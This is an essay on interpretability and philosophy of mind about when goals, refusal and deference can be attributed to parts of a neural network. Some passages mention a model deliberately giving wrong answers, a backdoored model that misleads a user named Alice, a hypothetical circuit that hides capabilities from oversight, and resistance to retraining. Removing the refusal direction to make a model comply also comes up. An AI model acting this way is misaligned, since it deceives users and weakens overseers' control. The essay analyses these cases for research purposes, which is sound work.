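# When is it justified to attribute goals and dispositions to parts of a neural network?

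## Network parts and the claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by the computations inside them. Researchers in this field often describe parts of a network in words that ordinarily apply to people, saying that one part refuses requests, another defers to the user, and another pursues a goal. A well-known example is the claim that a language model has a direction that makes it refuse.

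In the experiment behind the statement, researchers collect prompts that a chat model refuses and prompts that it answers, and record the model's internal numbers on both sets. They subtract the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones to get a list of numbers, r. The model tends to decline a harmless request if they add r inside it during processing, and to comply with harmful requests if they remove r. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) credits the finding to Arditi and colleagues (2024).

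So far these are facts about prompts, additions and output texts. Someone who concludes that the model "has a direction which makes it refuse" usually also means that the direction affects the model when nobody intervenes, that its function is to produce refusals, perhaps that it represents something, and that something is doing the refusing. Whether the experiment supports these further claims may differ from one claim to the next, and it also depends on what a direction is.

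### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to what arrived from below. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ, with some technical detail left out, as

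h′ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h_{ℓ−1} stands for the vectors output by the layer below. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer only adds to the vectors, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers up to that point have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

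The numbers in a network are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes new activations, including the vectors of the residual stream, for every input.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher singles out for study. The most obvious one is the neuron. An MLP first expands its input into a much longer list of numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry; a neuron is one of these entries. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so much of the field looked for other units. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention module. It computes how strongly each position should draw on each earlier position, and copies information from those positions accordingly.

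A direction is less like a part in the everyday sense. An activation with n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions, and a direction is a vector r of length one in that space. The product x·r measures how far an activation x extends along r, and researchers read it as the strength of some property. Nobody built a direction into the network, and the space contains infinitely many others. A direction also belongs to a particular layer and token position. Joad and colleagues read theirs from layer 20 in one model and layer 16 in another, at a token shortly before the start of the reply.

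A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and a degree of activity, which is zero on most inputs. A person or another language model then labels each latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The dictionary's contents depend partly on the training data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had them. Neurons remain a viable alternative to latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description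 as latents do.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a small model that must predict the next token after A B C A B. The model needs two heads to continue the pattern. A "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. At the final B, an "induction head" gives most weight to that position, which raises the probability of C.

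### How researchers find and test components

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart and then asking what each piece does, and starting with a human concept and then looking for a piece that fits it. Researchers found the refusal direction the second way. They had the word "refusal" before they had a component to attach it to, and their procedure would have returned some vector whether or not the network treats refusal as one thing.

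Four techniques do most of the work. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read a property off the activations, for instance whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In steering, they add a vector to the activations and watch how behaviour changes:

x′ = x + αr

The number α sets the strength. Its size means little by itself, since Joad and colleagues needed α = 100 in a Gemma model and only 2.5 in a Llama model. Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. For a direction of length one, the formula is

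x′ = x − (x·r)r

In a two-dimensional example, suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), so that x·r = 2. Steering with α = 3 gives x′ = (3.8, 3.4), whose component along r is 5. Ablation gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0 and which is otherwise unchanged. Patching replaces an activation in one run with one recorded in another. A researcher might copy one layer's activations from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless prompt and see whether the reply becomes a refusal. All these methods have limits. Steering, for example, may alter several properties at once.

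### Four claims about one direction

People who speak of "the refusal direction" may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it amounts to for the direction r |
|---|---|
| Causal | Adding r to the activations makes refusals more frequent, and removing it makes them rarer |
| Role | Producing or regulating refusals is the job of r in the network |
| Content | r represents something, for example that the request is harmful |
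| Agent-level | The model as a whole refuses, and activation along r realises that state |

The causal claim is closest to the experiment, though it also covers prompts that nobody tried. If turning up α makes refusals appear, then r can cause refusals, but the model's ordinary refusals may not come about through r. Ablation provides more direct evidence on that question than steering does. Joad and colleagues use their interventions to test the "representational relevance" of directions. They do not take them to establish causal mediation, which would mean that the prompt's normal influence on the reply passes through the direction.

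Showing that a part has an effect is not enough to show that producing that effect is its role. Pulling the fuse silences a radio, but the fuse's job is not to make music. Similarly, r might track something upstream of refusal, such as how dangerous the topic sounds, and pushing it to an extreme might still cause refusals. Joad and colleagues steered along eleven different directions, each derived from a different set of refused prompts, and all of them increased refusals by a similar amount. The increase alone therefore does not show which of the eleven, if any, has refusal as its job.

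The content claim differs in kind from the role claim, and either can be true without the other. A component might regulate refusals by making compliant openings less likely, without representing anything. Another component might represent that a request is harmful, even if the network uses that information only to choose a sober tone.

It can also be hard to tell which of several rival contents a part represents. For example, Joad and colleagues selected refusal latents by ranking them on how much more often each was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on benign prompts that it answered. Harm and refusal occur together in the first group and neither occurs in the second, so a latent that tracks harm could score the same as one that tracks the coming refusal. Harmful requests that the model obeys and harmless ones that it declines would help distinguish the two, but the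 researchers excluded these cases because they considered the model's behavior there already anomalous. They measured the latents just before the reply begins, where they expected to find the model's commitment to a response, but left separating input-driven from output-driven latents to later work.

The word "refuse" changes meaning in the agent-level claim. In the experiments, a refusal is a text that an automatic classifier labels as one, whereas a person who refuses has understood a request and declined it, normally for a reason. Lying is a clearer example. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that lying, as philosophers usually define it, requires beliefs and the ability to make statements, and that it is highly controversial whether even frontier models have either. Azaria and Mitchell titled their 2023 paper on probes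 for true and false sentences "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". A probe's accuracy is evidence that information is present in the activations, but it takes further argument to show that anything there amounts to knowing or lying. An agent-level claim also has two parts, that the model really refuses and that a single component realises the refusal, and the first might be true without the second.

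### Vehicle and content

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for things inside a network and for things in its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for things like a dog snout or the colour red, but sometimes called features "directions".

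Williams resolves the conflict with a long-standing distinction in philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or an activation's extent along a direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, usually some condition outside the network. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Researchers can therefore ask what a model represents and which of its parts do the representing, and these two questions may need different methods.

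The word "feature" is still used ambiguously, even though the problem has been identified. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it for a unit of a sparse autoencoder, which is a vehicle. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, which is a content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit components among its possible meanings. Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers now call the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary "latents" because "feature" has too many meanings.

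Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" that concept. Anyone who uses "refusal feature" in this sense names a vehicle, pairs it with a concept and makes a causal claim. "Presence or expression" covers both harm that is present in a request and refusal that the model expresses in its reply, which are different candidates for the content of r.

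Even if we knew what a component represents, we would still not know what attitude, if any, the network takes to that content. Williams and colleagues distinguish a proposition from the attitude someone takes to it, since believing that the house is on fire is quite different from intending to set it on fire. Likewise, the fact that a component represents where an exit is doesn't establish that the network wants to get there.

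### What depends on the label

These distinctions matter in practice because developers increasingly act on labels. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that more of the models' thinking now does not appear in their written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

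Suppose a developer labels a direction "deference" when it actually tracks how politely the user writes. A monitor on that direction would flag courteous users and miss a blunt user whose false claim the model gives in to. Subtracting the direction might change the tone of the model's replies without reducing its deference. Similarly, if a component labeled a "goal" only represents where the exit is, deleting it may leave the network unable to find the exit without removing its goal of reaching it. Wrong labels can also lead people to overlook relevant components. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the thousand latents most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, even though latents with harmless-sounding descriptions do contribute to it.

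A defensible label can still be too coarse to act on. Williams and colleagues describe three hypothetical circuits that standard methods might all flag as "deceptive" because each withholds information the model has. The first detects regulatory oversight and hides the model's ability to write malware. The second suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third responds to a report of chest pain and difficulty breathing by withholding a diagnosis and sending the user to emergency care. Williams and colleagues would remove only the first, but a developer who relied on the shared label would remove all three.

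## What dispositions and goals are

When people say that a model refuses harmful requests, they usually mean that it tends to refuse them and would refuse ones nobody has sent yet. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. Their standard example is fragility. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The obvious way to define a disposition is by what would happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed the simple conditional analysis:

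x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M were C to obtain.

On this analysis, a model is disposed to refuse harmful requests if it would refuse one when given it. In most tests of refusal, researchers rely on the same idea when they send a model requests and count its refusals. Three kinds of counterexample show that this method can give the wrong answer about whether a model has the disposition.

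A fink removes or supplies a disposition at the moment it is tested. In C. B. Martin's 1994 example, a device on a live wire cuts the current as soon as a conductor touches the wire, so nobody who touches it gets a shock. Similarly, an operator could run a chat model inside a program that detects harmful requests and, when one arrives, swaps in a copy of the weights fine-tuned to comply. If the original model is disposed to refuse, no test will show it. If instead the original is disposed to comply and the replacement refuses, every test will make the original seem disposed to refuse.

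A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) gives the example of a poison, which remains poisonous even when the person who swallows it has taken an antidote. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe what may be a mask in a language model. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, adds that the right answer will help to create a bioweapon, and tells the model to reply with only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model interpreted "letter only" as an instruction to modify how it normally refuses. If so, the model was still disposed to refuse, but the instruction kept the refusal from taking its usual form.

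A mimic produces the manifestation of a disposition in something that lacks the disposition. Handfield and Bird give an example in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2008). An iron pot is not fragile, but it will break when struck if someone has attached a grenade with a sensitive detonator. Similarly, a safety filter outside a language model can produce refusals even if the model has no disposition to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases an error message showed that a filter had blocked the request. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) leaves Claude Opus 5.5 out of its analysis because so many calls ended in refusals from a safety filter, which gave no reason. In one task, 89% of calls ended that way when the prompt listed a gamble before a sure option, and 1% when it listed the sure option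 first. The order of the options has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, so these refusals are poor evidence of a disposition to refuse harmful requests.

### Repairing the definition

Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and reject the counterexamples. Choi and Gundersen, for instance, hold that a glass wrapped in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. A drawback of this view is that two identical glasses can differ in their dispositions because of what surrounds them. Two identical copies of a model would also differ if only one of them ran inside the weight-swapping program.

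Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, thought that dispositions depend on what a thing is like in itself, and he changed the definition accordingly. Slightly simplified, it reads:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to give r.

This handles finks, because the original model has the relevant B and the swap prevents it from keeping B. Masks and mimics are harder, because B can remain throughout while the response fails to occur or occurs through an unusual process. Lewis thought that they only show how carefully we must specify the stimulus and the response. On his view, a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it without its antidote, and a fragile thing is disposed to break through a certain direct and standard process.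 But not every dispositional word specifies the process. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it disables the body's defences and other infections then kill the patient. "Refuse" seems more like "fragile", because a filter's block leaves the user without an answer, just as a refusal does, but the model hasn't refused.

Bird objects to including the absence of antidotes in the stimulus. Suppose someone who has taken dimercaprol, an antidote to arsenic, dies of a cobra bite. We cannot explain the death by saying that the venom kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison, since an antidote was present. The same problem arises with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. If we say that a model is disposed to refuse "when there is no jailbreak", we cannot use that disposition to explain why it refused a request that came with a failed jailbreak. We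 also cannot list every jailbreak to exclude, because nobody could complete the list.

Manley and Wasserman propose that something is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. This definition suits language models well, because it allows one model to be more disposed to refuse than another. But someone has to choose and weight the cases. If a model refuses 95 of 100 plain harmful requests and 5 of 100 that come with a jailbreak, its overall refusal rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on how much weight each kind of request gets.

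### The disposition and its basis

The property B in Lewis's definition is the causal basis of the disposition. In a glass, it might be weak bonding between molecules. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that every disposition has a causal basis, that the disposition is distinct from it, and that the disposition itself causes nothing. They argue for distinctness partly on the ground that fragile things can have different internal structures. If fragility were identical to weak bonding in one object and to an irregular atomic structure in another, those two properties would be identical to each other, and they are not. And if the basis and the blow are together enough to cause the breaking, then fragility, being distinct from the basis, plays no part in causing it.

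Armstrong disagreed, arguing that the fragility of a particular glass is identical to its microstructure. Lewis leaned towards the view that they are distinct but didn't accept that dispositions are causally idle. We don't need to settle the dispute here, because on either view the fragile thing is the glass, and its bonds make it fragile.

The same division applies to networks. The whole model refuses, and a component is at best all or part of the basis of the model's disposition to refuse. A component has its own dispositions, such as to make compliant openings less likely when it is active, but these may look quite unlike the model's disposition. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator whose processor has the main step of adding two single digits and perhaps a carried 1. Although the processor seems to be the part that really adds, without the memory its disposition may not look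 much like a disposition to add long numbers.

An object has the basis of a disposition before the stimulus arrives, but a network has no activation along the refusal direction r until it receives a prompt. The basis of the disposition to refuse must therefore lie in the weights, including those that produce activation along r on harmful prompts and those that turn that activation into a refusal. The activation is more like a crack spreading through struck glass, which is a stage in the process of breaking.

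Whether a thing has a disposition also depends on where we draw its boundary. In another of Handfield and Bird's examples, a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. Engineers add boron rods and a fail-safe mechanism that drops them into the pile when radiation rises. The uranium is still disposed to melt down, but the whole installation is not. Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing lacks a disposition if it contains a permanent fink or mask for that disposition, though one of its parts may still have it.

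Suppose that fine-tuning leaves a model's machinery for refusing intact but adds a component that always suppresses its output. A researcher who found the machinery might infer that the model is disposed to refuse, but on this view that would be wrong. The "letter only" instruction is different because it lies outside the weights and is gone in the next conversation. Lewis would allow that the fine-tuned model is disposed both to refuse and not to refuse. Handfield and Bird reply that anyone who says this needs a principled reason for treating one of the two dispositions as the one that matters.

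When a filter outside a model blocks requests, the disposition to block them belongs to the filter, or to the product made up of model and filter. The model may have no such disposition. Lewis imagines a similar case, in which Willie is a weakling and a pacifist but his very big brother is neither. Messing with Willie is dangerous, but the disposition that protects him is his brother's.

### Refusal

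Li and colleagues classify refusals by first checking whether the response does what the user asked, because models sometimes say they refuse and then comply, or say they will comply and then don't. They then sort the failures to comply by whether the model cites inability, the provider's rules, the wrongness of the act, or no reason. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) also separates refusals because the model cannot do something from refusals because it should not. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses an automatic judge instructed to count replies as refusals if they cite ethical, legal or moral grounds and to ignore those that cite technical problems. The judge also counts a bare "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", which gives no reason.

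In the sense that matters for an agent-level claim, a system refuses a request if it could do what the user asks but doesn't, because it treats something about the request as a reason not to. A model that apologises and then complies has not refused, and neither has one that fails to find the telephone number of someone who doesn't exist.

The main difficulty is establishing that a model refuses a request because the request is harmful. A model can produce a sentence about ethics without any ethical consideration having influenced its reply. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about refusals or have only learned to react to a trigger. Researchers can test this by removing the harm from a request, keeping the wording as close as possible, and checking whether the model still refuses. A shared mechanism doesn't establish what kind of refusal is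 taking place, since Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusals from ignorance and refusals on safety grounds share a direction.

### Deference

"Deference" covers at least three things. A system can yield to someone's authority, which means doing or saying what they want because the decision is theirs. It can update on their word, which means becoming more confident of a claim because they made it. It can also accept correction or shutdown, which means not resisting when the people in charge change it or turn it off.

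Suppose a calendar lists a meeting on Wednesday, the user says it is on Tuesday, and the model writes "Tuesday" in an invitation. The model may have deferred to the user's authority to set the day, or it may have taken the user's word as evidence that the calendar is wrong. We could find out which by making the user unreliable but leaving them in charge. A model that treated the user's word as evidence should then go back to Wednesday, or at least query the date, while a model that deferred to authority should still write Tuesday. The same ambiguity arises in experiments where a model drops a correct answer after a user objects.

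Smith and colleagues ran into this problem when they told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was a different model called Qwen. Gemini kept to the new identity and was very hard to talk out of it. It might have been obeying the system prompt. But when they changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini did not hold on to the identity in the same way, although both prompts gave it an instruction. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself.

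Accepting correction is also different from agreeing. An employee can accept dismissal while thinking it is a mistake, and a model could agree with everything its users say and still work around an attempt to retrain it. Evidence that a component makes a model agree with users is therefore not evidence that it makes the model accept correction.

A model can also defer and refuse in the same act. The "chain of command" category in *Cannot or Should Not?* covers replies in which the model defers to the developer by refusing a user's instruction that the system prompt forbids. If amplifying a component produces more of these replies, the component could be involved in deference or in refusal.

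### Goal pursuit

A goal requires more than a disposition. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is disposed to mislead Alice, but it probably doesn't aim to make her believe anything. One popular philosophical view, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls narrow dispositionalism, holds that desiring something means having a suitable range of dispositions to act and to enter other mental states, and that it doesn't require conscious experience. If this is right, whether a system has a goal or just a reflex depends on which dispositions it has and how they relate to each other.

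A system that pursues a goal continues or starts again after an interruption, takes another route if one is blocked, and changes its behaviour when the goal moves. These traits come in degrees, which formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to quantify.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is persistent, since it keeps the heating on for as long as an open window lets in the cold. But it has only one way to warm the room, and if the boiler breaks, it will keep sending the same signal to turn it on. A heat-seeking missile turns when the aircraft turns and can reach it along many paths. A chess program is more flexible still, since it can find a new way to checkmate after each of its opponent's moves and will sacrifice its queen if that helps.

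These devices also help to separate acting towards an end, representing that end, and having been built for it. Engineers built the missile to hit aircraft, but it acts towards heat, since a hot enough flare will draw it away, and nothing inside it need represent an aircraft. The thermostat is the simplest of the three devices, but its dial setting is a fairly good candidate for a representation of its end. In chess, a discovered attack moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. Smith and colleagues point out that a program which searches through possible moves may play discovered attacks so often that opponents can rely on the pattern. Yet the search may produce each one separately, without any component that stands for discovered attacks, so failing to find such a component would not show that the pattern is absent.

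What a system was built for is an equally poor guide to what it represents. Natural selection shaped animals to spread their genes, but animals don't generally think about doing so. Smith and colleagues compare this to training a language model, which minimises loss. They would not necessarily expect "reduce training loss" to be a goal in the model's psychology.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

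It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it has a goal, because its actions depend on its beliefs as well as its desires. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets us reasonably guess the third. Usually we observe only the action. For example, a model that gives the wrong letter in reply to the bioweapon question may believe the letter is right and want to help. It may instead know the letter is wrong and want to stop the weapon, or it may think the scenario is fiction and want to play along.

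Animals pose the same problem in a milder form. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so when it runs to the kitchen counter we can infer that it believes there is food there. Smith and colleagues argue that with language models we often know neither the belief nor the goal, since it is contested what drives they have, if any. The models' apparent beliefs also shift with the prompt, and they readily treat a described situation as an invitation to role-play. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and asked who had most likely written them. It very often named an AI safety researcher, but seldom did so for prompts from real applications. If the model regards such scenarios as tests, a false statement in one of them is weak evidence about its willingness to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises the related objection that a model which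 can take on many roles has no single character to which we can attribute beliefs and goals.

Also, a chat model only produces text. If a man says that a safe is empty and then stands guard over it, his action shows that he thinks it isn't. When a chat model contradicts itself, we have two statements and no action to help us choose between them.

Many combinations of belief and goal fit a single action, but far fewer fit a whole series of actions. Researchers can rerun a model from exactly the same state with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a dog. If a model gives a wrong answer about viruses in a story where the right answer would help make a weapon, they can ask the question without the story to see whether the model knows the answer. They can also reverse the story, so that the right answer would ruin the weapon and the wrong one would help. A model that has the goal of stopping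 the weapon should now answer correctly, while one that is simply mistaken should give the same wrong answer. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of test, along with studying models that act, such as coding agents, whose actions can conflict with what they say. They also admit that some uncertainty remains even with people. If I say that I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

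The reply works when researchers can change what a model believes without also changing the role it plays. The contrast between "you are Qwen" and "pretend you are Qwen" suggests that this is sometimes possible, but researchers have to check each case separately. A goal that explains what an agent does across many varied tasks is therefore much easier to defend than one inferred from a single chat response. Looking inside the network runs into the same problem. To show that a probe detects an intention to deceive, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model has that intention, and at present they get most of those labels from its behaviour.

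## Real patterns and predictive success

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that beliefs and goals are real if assuming them lets us predict behaviour reliably and with little computation. If he is right, we could often find out whether a network has a goal without looking inside it, and we would accept a claim about a component only if it improved our predictions.

### The intentional stance

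Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how we know that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. We can easily predict from the intentional stance that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but nobody could work this out by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals along the nerves.

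A method of prediction can be useful without describing anything real, and some critics thought that this was true of the intentional stance. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points but which physicists have good reason to take seriously. By contrast, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost is just as well defined, but nobody has any use for it. His argument that beliefs are like centres of gravity has four premises:

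1. We can predict something only if there is some order in it.
2. Talk of beliefs and desires predicts human behaviour very well. Even philosophers who disagree about whether beliefs exist, such as Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland, accept this.
3. Order in some data is a real pattern if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it.
4. A pattern in behaviour can be real even if nothing inside the system has the same structure.

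He concludes that beliefs are real, although the brain need not contain a separate item for each one. Fodor would reject the fourth premise, because he thought the pattern in our behaviour must come from a cleaner pattern of structures in the brain.

### Bar codes and gliders

To explain the third premise, Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars. Random noise then changed some of the dots, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the worst.

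Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is usually cheaper to send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, an efficient list costs about H(p) bits per dot, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1% noise and about 730 at 25%. At 50% it takes the full 900, so the description saves no bits. Dennett therefore resists saying that the bar code is still in the last picture, even though the same program produced it.

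Dennett answers Fodor's view with another set of pictures. He scattered black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly chose a small window at random and gave every dot in it the colour of the majority. This produced five bars with fairly sharp edges, although the process contained no sharp edges. Similarly, a model's refusals could follow a simple rule even if no component of the model does. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, makes a similar point with one of Dennett's examples. We believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if we have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief.

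The Game of Life shows how a pattern can be useful even when we know the underlying mechanism completely. The game uses a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. The cells don't move, but one arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Another arrangement, the eater, can destroy a glider that runs into it and then repair itself. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict a collision without calculating the state of each cell, as long as no stray debris gets in the way. Players have designed very large machines in these terms, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess.

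Like the glider, a refusal direction can be real even though nobody built it into the network and it may not line up with any neuron.

### A refusal rule in bits

Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 prompts and it refuses half of them. Listing the outcomes takes one bit per prompt, or 1,000 bits. Suppose also that half the prompts are harmful and that the rule "refuses if and only if harmful" is wrong about 3% of them. Anyone who has the prompts can then work out every outcome from the rule and its exceptions. The exceptions cost

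1,000 × H(0.03) ≈ 194 bits

The pattern is real by Dennett's criterion if stating the rule takes less than the remaining 806 bits.

That is only about 100 characters of ordinary text. The rule fits only because we have assumed that both parties already agree which prompts are harmful. If they needed a three-page policy to decide, the policy would be part of the description and the saving would disappear. Dennett makes a similar point about naming his pictures A to F. Sending the letter "F" seems to take fewer bits than sending the 900-bit picture, but a general system would need a name for every possible picture, and those names would take 900 bits each.

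However, the rule takes a fixed number of bits to state, while the number of bits it saves grows with the number of prompts. For 100,000 prompts with the same error rate, the rule would save about 80,600 bits, so a policy could be several pages long and still take fewer bits to state than it saves. A rule that held only for the first 1,000 prompts would be of little use. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and distinguishes between regularities that persist in new data from the same system and accidents of one sample.

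### What a component must add

Suppose the researcher then finds that the model refuses whenever its activation along the refusal direction r is above some threshold, again with exceptions on 3% of prompts. If these are the same 30 prompts as before, the new rule doesn't correctly predict any case that the old one got wrong. It may also be much longer, because writing out r takes 65,536 bits if it consists of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each. A recipe for calculating r from two sets of prompts is far shorter, but only someone who has the network can use it.

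A description that mentions r is a pattern of its own if it predicts something that the behavioural rule gets wrong, such as some of the exceptions. For instance, activation along r might be high on harmless prompts that the model refuses because they sound dangerous. If the threshold on r gets 20 of the 30 exceptions right and makes no new mistakes, the error rate falls to 1% and encoding the exceptions takes 81 bits instead of 194.

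The larger gain comes from predicting what happens when someone changes the network. Suppose the researcher repeats the 1,000 prompts with r ablated, and the model now refuses only 30 of the 500 harmful ones and none of the others. Over all 2,000 runs, the rule "refuses if and only if harmful" is wrong 500 times, and listing its exceptions takes about 1,620 bits. Adding the short clause "unless r is ablated, in which case it answers" reduces the errors to 60 and the list to about 390 bits, which is more than 1,200 bits shorter. But if ablating a random direction had the same effect, the clause would predict equally well without naming r, and r would not be part of the pattern.

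Some researchers apply the same test to a network's internal computations instead of its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines structure as compressibility, and holds that internal structure forms in a model as it learns to generalise. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes describing components in a code where shorter descriptions are also easier to interpret. If nobody can find a shorter description of a component in that code, that suggests it has no simpler interpretation.

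### Rival patterns

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich betting on what comes next if they allow for their error rates. Brown may say that what Jones treats as noise is really pattern, but Jones can answer that his method is quicker and lets him make more bets. They could also disagree in this way when interpreting a person, Ella. Their predictions about her might agree in general and be equally reliable in the long run, yet Brown might predict that she will kill herself and Jones that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can treat this case as noise, as Brown does when he is wrong about what Ella orders for dinner.

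Dennett thinks that in such a case both patterns are real and no deeper fact decides between them. An interpretation still fails if its defenders need increasingly strange excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. By this reasoning, "this model refuses what is harmful" and "this model refuses what would embarrass its developer" could both be correct if each made a few errors on different prompts and neither did better overall.

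Many philosophers want more than this. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, finds the notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate to support our sense that minds are real, and objects that Dennett avoids saying how the intentional level relates to the physical one. John Haugeland, who criticised Dennett in "Pattern and Being", was concerned with what makes it possible to recognise a pattern wrongly. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, he held that objectivity depends on standards that define a domain. For example, we can recognise a piece as a rook because we know the standards of chess. The same paper objects that his account still leaves our relation to the world too close to mere convention.

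His concern applies to labels in interpretability. If a researcher calls r "refusal" because it is active when the model refuses, and then counts whatever r produces as a refusal, no result could show that the label is wrong. The researcher needs a way to identify refusals without referring to r.

James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to make Dennett's criterion stricter. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) quotes and criticises their definition, which requires a pattern to support predictions about new cases and to have an encoding with less "logical depth" than the complete list. Logical depth is roughly the amount of computation needed to get from a short description to the data. A pattern also fails the definition if another real pattern with lower logical depth gives the same predictions. If the behavioural rule takes less computation than the threshold on r, this last condition rules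 out the threshold in the case where both had the same 30 exceptions.

McAllister objects that this last condition allows only one real pattern per data set, whereas scientists routinely find several. For example, the same measurements of sea level contain three patterns. Sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end.

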